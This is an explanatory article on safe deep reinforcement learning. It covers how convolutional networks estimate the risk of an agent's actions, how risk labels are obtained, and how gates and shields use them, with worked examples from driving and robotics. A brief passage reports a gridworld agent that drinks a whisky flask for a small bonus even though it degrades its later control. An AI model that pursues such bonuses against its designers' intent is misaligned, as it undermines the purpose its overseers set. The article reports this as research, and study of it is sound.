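# Convolutional neural networks for estimating the risk of actions in safe deep reinforcement learning

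## Why does an exploring agent need a separate estimate of risk?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number after each action that measures how well things are going, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks for this, so the agent can learn directly from camera images. Safe reinforcement learning also tries to prevent accidents during training, afterwards, or both. One way to do this is to train a second network, called a risk estimator. It outputs a risk score, usually between 0 and 1, that measures how dangerous a state or proposed action is.

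The example here is a car learning to drive on a lakeside road. It has a front camera and chooses ten times a second whether to steer left, steer right, accelerate or brake. Driving into the lake is the catastrophe, the outcome its designers never want to happen, even during training.

### Learning from reward

The state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, such as the car's position, its speed, and whether the road is wet. The agent usually gets only an observation of the state, here a camera image. Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that the same image can come from many places that call for different actions. A single frame also doesn't show speed, so designers often feed in the last few frames together. The reward is the number the agent receives after each action, such as one point per metre of road covered. The policy is the rule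 the agent uses to choose an action in each state.

A good policy earns a high return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. In Murphy's example with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The discount factor also sets how far ahead the agent plans, which is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. With ten steps a second and γ = 0.95, that is two seconds, and a penalty for a crash five seconds away would count at about 8 per cent of its full size.

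Q-learning is a standard way to find a good policy. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it would get by taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. After each step it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the current estimate for braking at a bend is 40. The car brakes, earns 1 point, and reaches a state whose best action has an estimated value of 50. With γ = 0.95 the target is 1 + 47.5 = 48.5, and with α = 0.1 the estimate rises to 40.85. A table can hold these values for a board of a few dozen squares, but there are far too many possible camera images for a table, so a deep Q-network computes the values instead.

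### What random exploration costs

An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value would never find out whether its low estimates were wrong, so it has to explore by trying actions whose consequences it does not yet know. The usual method is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest Q-value. Designers start ε near 1 and lower it during training.

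Suppose the car is on a stretch where one of its four actions, steering left, ends in the lake. Each time the car passes, the chance that the random draw picks that action is ε/4. Even with ε down to 0.01, this is one in 400, and the chance of at least one plunge in a thousand passes is about 92 per cent. This is true even if the agent has already learned that steering left is bad, because the random draw does not depend on the Q-values.

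Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, made safe exploration one of five practical research problems on accidents in machine learning. Their question was how to keep exploratory actions from having negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh what the agent learns from them. They observed that epsilon-greedy makes no attempt to avoid danger, and that cleverer exploration might do worse, since a bad plan followed consistently can do more harm than scattered random moves. They also thought it should often be possible to predict which actions are dangerous from very little knowledge. (Someone who wants to learn about tigers can tell that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.)

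A year later, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) measured the problem in a gridworld experiment. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a robot on a small island had to reach a goal without stepping into the water, which would break it. They trained two deep reinforcement learning agents for a million steps each: Rainbow, an improved deep Q-network, and A2C, which draws its actions from a learned probability distribution. Both solved the task, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times during training. Rainbow's probability of choosing a random move, ε, fell linearly from 1.0 to 0.01 over 900,000 steps, which amounts to about 455,000 random moves. The agents received the grid as clean numbers, so poor perception was not the cause. The environment even supplied the distance to the nearest water, but neither algorithm had a mechanism for using it. A physical car, unlike a gridworld, can't simply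 be reset after an accident.

### Why the reward cannot do the job alone

A large penalty for driving into the lake teaches the agent only after the car has gone in, and as the one-in-400 calculation shows, it has no effect on the actions the agent picks at random. Forbidding random actions with low Q-values would tend to suppress harmless experiments along with those that wreck the car, because an action can have a low Q-value without being dangerous. Braking on an empty straight, for example, scores badly because it wastes time.

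Q-learning also ignores the damage done by an agent's own random moves, because it estimates the value of the best policy as if the agent could follow it. Leike and colleagues demonstrated this with a flask of whisky that gave the agent a small bonus but made 90 per cent of its later moves random. Rainbow, an agent based on Q-learning, drank the whisky. When they replaced Q-learning with Sarsa, an update rule that learns the value of what the agent actually does, the agent avoided the flask. On the lakeside road, plain Q-learning would likewise rate the fast line along the water's edge highly while the agent still sometimes steered at random.

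A policy with a high expected return can also have a poor worst case. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reproduce an example by Heger in which one policy has an expected return of 311 and a worst case of 44, while another earns 310 every time (leaving aside a small term common to both). Ordinary reinforcement learning selects the first because its expected return is higher. García and Fernández also object to building caution into the action values, because the distorted values no longer show how useful each action is in the long run. With a separate risk score, an agent can screen both random and greedy actions without changing its Q-values.

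Designers have alternatives to learning a risk score. One is to hard-code a response to known dangers. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot helicopter that gains altitude automatically whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. Another alternative is to have a person check risky actions. But an exploring agent acts too often, and perhaps too fast, for a person to check everything, so the agent needs to be a good judge of which actions are risky. Amodei and colleagues called this a key challenge, and a risk estimator is one attempt to meet it.

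A separate risk estimator still needs examples of danger, whether from past accidents, a simulator or a human supervisor. García and Fernández argue that random exploration has to visit a bad state before anyone can label it bad, and that avoiding such states completely is impossible without some outside knowledge. But the estimator may not need many examples. A few plunges into the water at one bend might be enough for it to flag every other bend with water behind it, depending on how well the network generalises from one image to another.

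### Reading danger from pixels

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In a greyscale image, each number is the brightness of one pixel. A convolutional network processes the grid with filters, which are small grids of weights, say three by three. The network lays a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel under it, adds the nine products, and writes the sum into a new grid. Then it slides the filter along and repeats.

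A filter whose three rows are each −1, 0, 1 detects vertical edges. Over plain asphalt, the products cancel and the sum is zero. Over a patch that is dark on the left (0.2) and bright on the right (0.9), the sum is 3 × 0.7 = 2.1. The new grid is a map of vertical edges. Training adjusts the weights until the network's final output is accurate, so designers do not write them by hand. A second layer applies its own filters to the first layer's maps and responds to combinations of edges, such as corners or stripes. Later layers respond to larger patterns, such as a kerb, a wheel or a shoreline. The last layers combine these responses into the output, which can be one Q-value per action or a single risk score.

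A convolutional network suits an agent that works from pixels because it applies each filter across the whole image. What it learns about a shoreline on the left also applies on the right. Reusing filters also saves weights. Connecting every pixel of an 84-by-84 image to 1,000 units takes about seven million weights, while 32 three-by-three filters take 288. The design is slightly awkward for estimating danger, because water is a hazard straight ahead but not at the edge of the picture. The final layers therefore have to keep track of where a pattern was.

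### Two families of safe reinforcement learning

García and Fernández's 2015 survey, the earliest listed in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), divides safe reinforcement learning methods into those that change the agent's objective and those that change how it explores. A risk estimator can be used in both.

Methods that change the objective may maximise the worst case instead of the average, set limits that the policy must respect, or subtract a measure of risk from the return. The last option gives the estimator its clearest role. In a version due to Geibel and Wysotzki, the agent maximises

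E[return] − β × ρ

where ρ is the discounted probability of ending in an error state and β is the price the designer puts on risk. The catch is that the agent learns ρ by visiting error states repeatedly. According to García and Fernández, most methods that change the objective aim at a safe policy at the end of training and are less concerned with safety on the way.

Methods that change exploration leave the objective as it is. Some bring in outside knowledge, such as demonstrations or advice from a teacher. Others use a risk measure to influence the choice of action. García and Fernández built a system that combined both. It stored states the agent had already visited safely, and the teacher took over when the current state was further than a set distance from all of them. They came to think that this abrupt switch could happen too late, so they replaced it with a probability of following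 the teacher that rose smoothly with the distance. The system already had a risk score and a rule for acting on it, but it computed the score with a distance formula, where later work uses a neural network. A distance formula would probably fail on raw camera images, since images of the same bend in a road at noon and at dusk differ in nearly every pixel.

The families overlap, as the survey acknowledges, because an agent with a new objective will also explore differently. Current surveys divide the field another way. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes constrained optimisation, safety shields that correct actions, risk-sensitive methods, and extensions to several agents at once. Constrained optimisation is now the most common formalism. The environment returns a cost c alongside the reward, and the agent maximises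 its return while keeping the expected total cost below a limit d. Many algorithms do this by training on the adjusted reward r − λc, raising the multiplier λ when the cost exceeds the limit and lowering it when the cost is below the limit. Kushwaha and colleagues note that such agents may break the limit during training if λ is too small and learn slowly if it starts too large. They also mention that a separate classifier of safe and unsafe actions, in effect a risk estimator, can supply the cost.

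A shield instead checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces it if it looks unsafe. The check can use a model of the environment, a formal specification or a learned predictor. In theory a shield allows no violations, but with a learned predictor, this guarantee holds only as far as the predictor is right. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists both approaches, safety constraints and action filtering, among its recurring themes.

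### The loop

With a risk estimator in place, each step of training runs as follows.

1. **Observe.** The camera delivers the latest frames.
2. **Propose.** The policy picks an action, either the best known one or a random one.
3. **Score.** The risk estimator takes the frames and, in most designs, the proposed action, and outputs a risk score.
4. **Gate or penalise.** A gate compares the score with a threshold. Below the threshold the action goes through; above it, the gate stops the action and a safer one takes its place. A penalty lets the action through and subtracts a multiple of the score from the reward.
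5. **Act.** The car carries out the action, and the environment returns a reward and the next frames.
6. **Learn.** The agent updates its Q-values or its policy. In some systems the risk estimator trains on the new data as well.

Suppose the car is about to accelerate into a bend and the risk score is 0.35. A gate with a threshold of 0.2 makes it brake instead. A penalty with a weight of 10 lets it accelerate but reduces a reward of 1 to −2.5, so the penalty can protect the car only later, after the agent has learned from the lower reward.

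In step 6, it is easy to record the result under the wrong action. If the gate replaced accelerating with braking, recording the result under accelerating would teach the agent that accelerating into the bend was fine. Leike and colleagues faced the same problem in another of their gridworlds, where an interruption mechanism overrode the agent's moves. Their result depended on a small change to their code that made Rainbow learn from the action actually taken.

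The risk estimator also differs from an ordinary image classifier because its predictions affect which images it receives later. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that in standard deep learning, a prediction on one test item does not affect later items, whereas in reinforcement learning, past decisions affect future ones. For example, if a gate blocks every approach to the lake, the agent takes no more pictures at the water's edge.

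## What does the risk score measure, and where do its training labels come from?

In the lakeside example, accelerating into the bend had a risk score of 0.35. That could mean a 35 per cent chance of ending in the lake within two seconds, a certainty of ending there somewhat later, or only that the water is close. The meaning depends on the target, the quantity designers train the network to predict. Four targets are common, and researchers tend to call all of them "risk".

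### Four targets

The simplest target is an immediate verdict on an action a in a state s:

D(s, a) = 1 if taking a in s is catastrophic, and 0 if it is not

A network trained on these yes-or-no labels outputs a number between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the correct label is 1. An estimate for the last action before an accident comes too late to prevent it. For example, a car travelling at 80 kilometres an hour, ten metres from the water, will end up in the water no matter what it does next.

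A k-step probability looks further ahead:

P_k(s, a) = Pr(catastrophe within k steps | take a in s, then follow policy π)

The horizon k is the number of future steps the score covers. At ten steps a second, k = 20 covers two seconds, and an accident on step 21 does not count.

Discounted risk has no such cut-off. Later accidents simply count for less, as later rewards do in the return:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

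Here c is 1 if the step enters a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and E is the average over possible outcomes. If the car goes into the lake, the score is 1 and the second term is zero. If it stays on the road, the score is γ times the average score one step later. The formula resembles the Q-learning rule but, like Sarsa, uses the action the policy actually takes. Researchers call a network trained this way a safety critic. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) describes an early one and uses the discount factor to limit how far back an accident affects the scores.

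A severity score is a formula applied to physical quantities. One version, for a car following another, is

severity = speed ÷ distance to the vehicle ahead

At 20 metres per second, a gap of 40 metres gives 0.5 and a gap of 10 metres gives 2. The designer can then rescale the results to between 0 and 1. Producing these labels doesn't require any crashes, but the score is not a probability, and it is useful only if the formula's results correlate with real accidents.

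### One fall, several scores

If an agent is certain to fall into a pit on its third step from now, the k-step probability is 0 for k = 2 and 1 for k = 3.

Discounted risk is calculated backwards from the fall. The third step enters the pit, so its score is 1. The second step has c = 0, so its score is γ × 1 = γ. The first step, which the agent is about to take, has a score of γ × γ = γ², which is 0.81 for γ = 0.9 and 0.49 for γ = 0.7.

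A gate with a threshold of 0.5 would stop the agent in the first case and let it continue in the second, although the fall is equally certain in both. A threshold therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the horizon. Discounted risk also mixes how likely an accident is with how soon it will happen, so an action with an 81 per cent chance of an immediate fall and no danger afterwards also scores 0.81.

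Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, tuned the discount factor and the threshold together for each of their tasks. For a real surgical robot avoiding obstacles they used γ = 0.55 with a threshold of 0.05, and in one version of a simulated task, pulling a block out from among others, γ = 0.85 with a threshold of 0.35. The second threshold is seven times the first, yet the two settings give almost the same warning. A certain collision exceeds the threshold from five steps away on the surgical robot (0.55⁵ = 0.0503) and from six steps away in the block task (0.85⁶ = 0.377). (In their version of the equation c marks the current state, not the step that enters the catastrophe. This adds one more factor of γ, so the pit would score 0.73 or 0.34.)

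With γ = 1, the score would be the probability that a catastrophe ever happens, provided each episode ends at the first one. This would make the score easier to interpret but harder to use. When Thananjeyan and colleagues mapped the scores in their navigation tasks, a higher γ gave earlier warning near obstacles, but too high a value gave high scores to so many states that safe and unsafe ones became hard to tell apart.

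### Who acts next

The k-step probability and discounted risk both depend on the policy the agent follows afterwards. On the stretch of road where steering left ends in the lake, a car that picks among its four actions at random has a 1 − (3/4)³, or 58 per cent, chance of plunging in within three steps. With the same camera image, the chance is about 0.7 per cent if the car makes a random move only one time in a hundred and otherwise stays on the road.

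So designers have to decide which policy's future behaviour the score should describe. Thananjeyan and colleagues train their critic on the combined behaviour of a task policy and a recovery policy, a second policy that takes over in danger only to return the agent to safety. A low score from this critic means an action is safe when the recovery policy is available to take over, so it would be a mistake to keep using the scores with the recovery policy switched off.

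Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, tie the score to a fixed fallback instead. Cutting the power to a humanoid robot makes it fall over, so an emergency stop has to run a controller that brings the robot to a stable standing pose. They score each state by the probability that this controller reaches the pose within a time limit, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint pushed past its limit. One minus this probability is close to a k-step probability, though stricter, since a robot that stays upright but never reaches the pose also counts as a failure. This score does not change meaning while the task policy learns, but if engineers improve the fallback, they have to compute the labels again.

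Some designers also bias the score deliberately. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains its critic to overestimate the probability of failure, so that errors fall on the cautious side. This gives up some calibration, the agreement between scores and frequencies. (With good calibration, one in ten of the actions scored 0.1 is in fact dangerous.)

### Scoring a state or an action

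On the lakeside stretch, steering left is certain to end in the lake, and the other three actions are harmless for now. A score for the state alone, under a random policy, averages these four risks to 0.25. A gate with only this number would have to block every action or none. With a score for each action, it could block steering left and allow the rest.

Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, compared three ways of scoring risk on a simulated robot arm. Scoring only the current state tended to trigger a response too late, when the arm was already in a risky position. Scoring the state and action together avoided this. When the arm chose actions at random, predicting the next state and scoring that gave the longest time between collisions for a given share of replaced actions, but it required knowing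 where the moving obstacles would be a step later. On a road, that means predicting what other drivers will do.

### Labels from accidents

One way to label states needs only a detector that recognises an accident after it happens. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) wait until an episode ends in a catastrophe, then label the last few states dangerous and the earlier ones safe. If the cut-off is 20 steps, a 500-step drive that ends in the lake produces 20 dangerous examples and 480 safe ones. The method needs a real accident for every batch of dangerous examples.

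These labels contain errors in both directions. If the car drove sensibly until it randomly steered left once, most of the 20 "dangerous" states were harmless. If it had been speeding for three seconds, ten of the "safe" states were dangerous. Over many episodes the errors partly cancel, because sensible driving usually ends without an accident.

Lipton and colleagues define a danger state as one from which a catastrophe is only a few steps away. They point out that "A car cannot be parked this second, underwater one second later." By this definition, much of a lakeside road is dangerous even with a careful driver, since any driver could turn into the water. But the hindsight labels record where the agent's own behaviour led, so the network learns the probability of a catastrophe within k steps under that behaviour.

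The score also depends on the mix of training examples. Lipton and colleagues draw half of each batch from the dangerous examples and half from the safe ones. If only 1 per cent of states are dangerous, a score of 0.5 after this balanced training corresponds to a true probability of 1 per cent, and a score of 0.9 to about 8 per cent. The ranking of states is unchanged, but anyone who read the score as a probability would be far too cautious. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a much lower collision sampling ratio, 0.015, to keep failures from making the robot too cautious. The robot's collision rate was 5.34 per cent lower than with plain imitation of the recorded behaviour.

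*SAC-Loco* (2025) improves on the fixed cut-off for a four-legged robot. The method collects the states from the 150 steps before each failure and trains a recovery policy that starts from them. It then runs that policy from each state and labels the state by whether the robot recovers. A state shortly before a fall can therefore count as safe if the recovery policy can save the robot.

### When no action is certain to be safe

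An accident shows that something was dangerous, but no finite number of accident-free episodes can prove that an action is safe in the strict sense, meaning that it never leads to an unsafe state. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, therefore do without safe labels. They train a classifier F to distinguish state–action pairs in trajectories that ended in an accident from pairs drawn at random from everything the agent has done. The random pairs can include dangerous ones, so nobody has to certify them as safe.

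They define the classifier's ideal output as

F(s, a) = p(s, a | unsafe) × p(unsafe) ÷ [p(s, a | unsafe) × p(unsafe) + p(s, a)]

where p(s, a) is how often the pair occurs overall and p(unsafe) is how common unsafe trajectories are. By Bayes' theorem, the risk r of a pair is p(s, a | unsafe) × p(unsafe) ÷ p(s, a). Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by p(s, a) gives F = r ÷ (r + 1), and so

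r = F ÷ (1 − F)

A pair that always leads to an accident has r = 1 and F = 0.5, because it carries equal weight in both groups. A pair with F = 0.2 has a risk of 0.25. Zhang and Guo restrict F to between 0 and 0.5, which keeps the risk between 0 and 1.

The training algorithm does not quite follow the formula. The formula counts every pair on an unsafe trajectory, but the algorithm adds only the final step, the one that caused the accident, to the dangerous examples. The learned score is therefore closer to a measure of immediate danger, and any earlier warning depends on the network giving similar scores to similar states. The formula also requires accidents to count in proportion to how often they occur, but the algorithm does not specify the ratio of dangerous to safe examples. If one pair in ten came from an unsafe trajectory and the designer drew equal numbers of pairs from safe and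 unsafe trajectories, a true risk of 0.05 would come out as about 0.32.

The agent loses reward in proportion to the predicted risk of its next step, and ends the episode early if that risk exceeds 0.9. To estimate how early it will stop, Zhang and Guo assume that risk rises linearly before an accident. An agent that starts at zero risk, 100 steps from an accident, would then stop at step 90. This assumption may be reasonable for a robot slowly losing its balance, but not for a child running into the road, where the risk rises suddenly.

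Zhang and Guo tested their method on four simulated robots (Ant, Cheetah, Hopper and Humanoid), where a violation meant falling over or, for Humanoid, the head reaching the ground. Each method ran three times per robot, for a million steps. Their method earned far more reward per violation than two methods that penalise or constrain risk without a model of the robot's movements. Compared with a third method, which learns such a model, it did slightly worse on Ant and Cheetah and better on Hopper and Humanoid. They plotted reward against violations and reported no separate measure of the classifier's accuracy. The results support the training method as a whole, but they can't show whether a predicted risk of 0.9 meant a 90 per cent chance of a fall.

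### Failures collected on purpose

Designers can also cause accidents deliberately, under supervision, before the agent starts to explore. For the surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues repeatedly placed the instrument at a random position and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. Of the 6,000 steps they recorded, 649 contained a collision. Another neural network detected the collisions from the robot's own readings, so these labels could be wrong too. For the block task, they added random noise to the controls once the gripper was close, and counted a violation when any block tilted by 15 degrees or more. Only 363 of the 20,000 steps contained a violation.

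In the block task, Thananjeyan and colleagues got much worse results without training on these failures beforehand, but good results with only 1,000 of the recorded steps. If violations were as common in those steps as in the full set, there would be about 18 of them. This suggests that an estimator can learn from a small number of well-chosen violations, at least when the hazard always looks much the same.

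*SAFER* (2026) stages more varied failures in a driving simulator. Its drivers are copies of a reinforcement learning agent saved at different points in training, so their mistakes range from a beginner's to a nearly competent driver's, and include late braking and running red lights. Episodes continue after a mistake so that the data include its consequences. An expert driving policy then labels every state with the action it would have taken. A test track with a safety driver could serve the same purpose, as long as the failures were recoverable.

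### Labels from simulated rollouts

A simulator can also show whether the fallback would have worked from a given state, which can't be determined in hindsight. Sun and colleagues load a recorded state into the simulator, run the emergency stop to the end, and label the state by the outcome. No real robot falls, but each label requires a full simulated run. On hardware, the method would be dangerous, and also impractical because nobody can put a walking robot back into an arbitrary mid-stride position.

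Each run produces only a yes-or-no label, but the network can learn a probability from these labels. If the stop succeeds 80% of the time from similar states, ordinary training moves the network's output towards 0.8. Because failures are rare, Sun and colleagues weight successes and failures differently, which shifts the output away from the true frequency. To find more failures, they concentrate new runs on the kinds of state where the network's earlier predictions were worst.

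A simulator can also supply collision labels. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) uses them in one task, where the only label is whether a collision has occurred. It first trains an image classifier on these labels, then uses the classifier to train the safety filter, which has to account for future collisions. Any collision the classifier misses is also left out of the filter's training.

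### Human and machine judges

A person who watches the agent and blocks its dangerous actions can produce labels without accidents, but this takes many hours of attention. People also do not always agree on what is dangerous. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026), three researchers labelled threats in driving scenes, but only one knew the labelling rules in detail. The other two were at first about as inconsistent as untrained annotators, especially when an ambiguous scene called for a strict worst-case judgement.

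People can also judge imagined behaviour. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) uses human preferences to train agents inside a world model, a learned network that predicts what the agent will observe next. The agents entered no unsafe states in the real environment during training, while an ordinary reinforcement learning agent spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass.

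A newer approach replaces the human judge with a vision-language model. CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, measures how well a picture matches a sentence, so a designer can score danger by comparing each camera frame with "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, June 2026) reported that this score rose several steps before a collision in a racing simulator. Their September follow-up, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), found no such rise in the 40 steps before collisions. Adding the CLIP signals to training reduced catastrophes from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent of episodes in the hardest of three driving settings, but increased them from 14.0 to 32.7 per cent in the easiest.

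*It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (October 2026) gave a likely explanation. Tetteh and Fleming examined 130 collisions by agents that had never received the score. A measure based on the gap between each frame's match to "safe" captions and its match to "danger" captions changed about 20 steps before contact. But it fell by 1.37 standard deviations when hazards were far away and by only 0.34 when they were near, a drop small enough to be chance. Negating the safe captions made almost no difference. The score mostly measured whether the picture looked like a racing car on a track. A car that has gone askew is more likely to crash, so the score carries some information, but an estimator trained on it might well ignore an obstacle straight ahead on a clear track.

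### A severity score from simulated traffic

Labels computed from a formula are easy to produce and consistent, but someone has to choose the formula and the cut-off. *RCG* (2025) sorts driving behaviour into safe, neutral and unsafe by a computed score, and sets the cut-off so that the three classes are roughly equal in size. "Unsafe" therefore means roughly the worst third of the data, regardless of how dangerous the driving was overall.

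In *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Vehicles of Higher Automation Levels by Deep Learning*, Feth, Akram and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional network to predict a severity score from images. They recorded traffic in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with two virtual cameras 16 centimetres apart on a car's bonnet, and compared the two views to map how close each object was. After removing badly matched pairs, they had 106,170 scenes.

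A separate program computed the labels from the vehicles' positions. It first calculated the time headway, which is the distance to the nearest vehicle in front divided by the car's own speed. The label was one divided by the headway, capped at 20 and scaled to between 0 and 1, so a label of 0.21 meant a headway of 0.238 seconds. The program assumed that the other vehicle stood still and that the car might turn towards it, which exaggerated the danger. Feth and colleagues accepted this because a more realistic measure would have flagged so few scenes that they would have needed far more images.

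They trained the network on 70 per cent of the scenes and tested it on 20 per cent, where the mean squared error was 0.0147. To see how it would work as a warning system, they then called a scene critical if its headway was below 1.5 seconds, and counted the results over the whole data set:

| | Critical scene | Uncritical scene |
|---|---|---|
| Network predicts critical | 67,052 | 19,069 |
| Network predicts uncritical | 9,737 | 10,312 |

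The network classified 72.87 per cent of the scenes correctly. Always answering "critical" would have done almost as well, because 72.3 per cent of the scenes were critical. The network labelled 12.7 per cent of the critical scenes as uncritical (the miss rate) and 65 per cent of the uncritical scenes as critical (the false-alarm rate). These figures include the scenes used for training, so the results on new scenes could be worse.

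The scale of the labels was probably part of the problem. A headway of 1.5 seconds corresponds to a label of only 0.033, while the network's typical error was about 0.12, nearly four times as large. Feth and colleagues identified another major cause, which was that the labelling program took account of vehicles beside the car that the camera could not see, and these were often the closest. In one scene the label was 0.75 because of a vehicle right alongside, but the network predicted 0.39, apparently from the vehicle visible ahead. More training images of the same kind would not have fixed this, because the images lacked the information that the label was based on. Feth and colleagues concluded that the system was still far from usable where safety depended on it.

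## How does a convolutional network turn an image and an action into a risk score?

Feth and colleagues' network received only images, but a network that screens actions also needs to know which action the agent proposes. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) built a very small network of this kind for Pong, the Atari table-tennis game. They defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle going close to the bottom of the screen. A person watched the agent play for about four hours and blocked every move that would have taken the paddle there. The network learned from these decisions which moves to block, and it later stopped every catastrophe in Pong.

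### One pass through the Pong network

The input is a colour image 105 pixels high and 80 wide, with red, green and blue values for each pixel. The first convolutional layer has four filters. Each covers a three-by-three patch in all three colours, so it has 27 weights. The filters move two pixels at a time (a stride of 2), so the output is roughly half the height and width of the input. Assuming no padding (a border of zeros around the image), each filter produces a map of 52 by 39 numbers. Each number then goes through an activation function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

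The second layer applies four more filters to these maps and shrinks them to 25 by 19. Each number now depends on a seven-by-seven patch of the original image, which is large enough to show the end of the paddle.

The network puts the four maps into one list of 25 × 19 × 4 = 1,900 numbers, called features. Each image position has its own places in the list, so later layers can treat a paddle at the bottom differently from the same paddle at the top. Saunders and colleagues left out the pooling layers that many image classifiers have. Pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small block of a map, which loses some information about position.

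Next comes the action, as a one-hot vector. This is a list with a 1 in the place of the proposed action and 0 everywhere else. Pong has six actions in the standard Atari software, so the full list has 1,906 numbers. Ten hidden units each take a weighted sum of the whole list, and ten more take weighted sums of the first ten. The last layer combines these into a single number z, called a logit, and the sigmoid function converts it into a risk score:

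p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88, and a logit of −3 gives 0.05.

The hidden units combine information from the image and the action. Suppose one unit adds up 2 if the paddle is low, 2 if the action is "down", and a constant −3. The total is 1 when a low paddle is about to move down. In every other case the total is negative and ReLU sets it to zero, so the unit responds only to the dangerous combination.

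With one constant, or bias, for each filter and unit, the weights add up as follows:

| Layer | Output | Weights and biases |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 52 × 39 × 4 | 112 |
| Second convolutional layer | 25 × 19 × 4 | 148 |
| First hidden layer | 10 | 19,070 |
| Second hidden layer | 10 | 110 |
| Output | 1 | 11 |
| Total | | 19,451 |

The first hidden layer has 98 per cent of the weights, but the convolutional layers do about 94 per cent of the multiplications, because they reuse each filter at every position.

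For two harder games, Space Invaders and Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues used four convolutional layers of 16 filters and two hidden layers of 20 units. On the same assumptions, the maps shrink to 5 by 4, leaving 320 features. This deeper network has roughly 14,500 weights, fewer than the Pong network, but each of its final features covers a patch of 31 by 31 pixels.

### Three ways to bring in the action

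When the action is an input, as in the Pong network, the network has to compute the risk of each action separately. This adds little computation, because the image features are the same for every action and only the small hidden layers have to run again.

A second design takes only the image and has one output per action, like a deep Q-network. One pass scores all six actions. But each training example has a label only for the action the agent took, so the output for a rarely tried action is trained on few examples. This design also can't handle continuous actions, such as a steering angle that may take any value. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* therefore used a variant of the deep Q-network for tasks with a short list of actions, and a critic that takes the action as an input for tasks with continuous actions.

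For continuous actions, Thananjeyan and colleagues gave the action its own layers. Their image critic, which decides when a recovery policy takes over, processes the image with three convolutional layers of 128, 64 and 16 filters. Two fully connected layers of 256 units turn the action into a longer list of numbers, called an embedding. The critic joins the embedding to the image features and passes them through two more layers of 256 units to a sigmoid, which outputs the risk score. The embedding probably helps because an action of two or three numbers could otherwise have little influence beside hundreds of image features. They also trained two copies of the critic and used the higher of the two scores to avoid underestimating the risk.

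Appending the action to the image features may not be enough when the action is a whole sequence of moves. In *Risk-Triggered Search*, Deng, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained small networks of equal size to tell dangerous plans from safe ones, comparing 17 plans that started from the same image. They measured the probability that a dangerous plan scored higher than a safe one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. With the image features alone, it was exactly 0.5 because every plan got the same score. Appending the plan raised it only to 0.547 in a navigation task and 0.527 with a robot arm, and both results were compatible with random guessing. When a world model first predicted where each plan would lead and the network scored those predictions, the probability was 0.791 in both tasks.

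*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller benefit from prediction. It compares a score for the current image with a score for the predicted result of a robot's next few moves. Using the prediction raised balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures and the share of successes classified correctly, from 0.744 to 0.764 with one robot policy and lowered it from 0.838 to 0.831 with another. Deng and colleagues compared plans from the same starting point, so the current image couldn't help tell them apart. Liu and colleagues compared whole runs, and the current image often already shows that a run is going wrong. A gate that chooses between actions has to compare options from the same starting point, as in Deng and colleagues' experiment.

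### What earlier frames add

Designers often stack the last few frames as extra channels, just as a colour image stacks red, green and blue, so that the network can detect speed as well as position. A filter with a weight of 1 on the newest frame and −1 on the previous one then gives zero where nothing has changed and a nonzero number where something has moved. Using four colour frames would increase the first layer of the Pong network from 112 weights to 436 without changing the other layers. Saunders and colleagues gave their risk estimator only one frame, which was enough for Pong because the danger depends mainly on the paddle's position and the proposed move.

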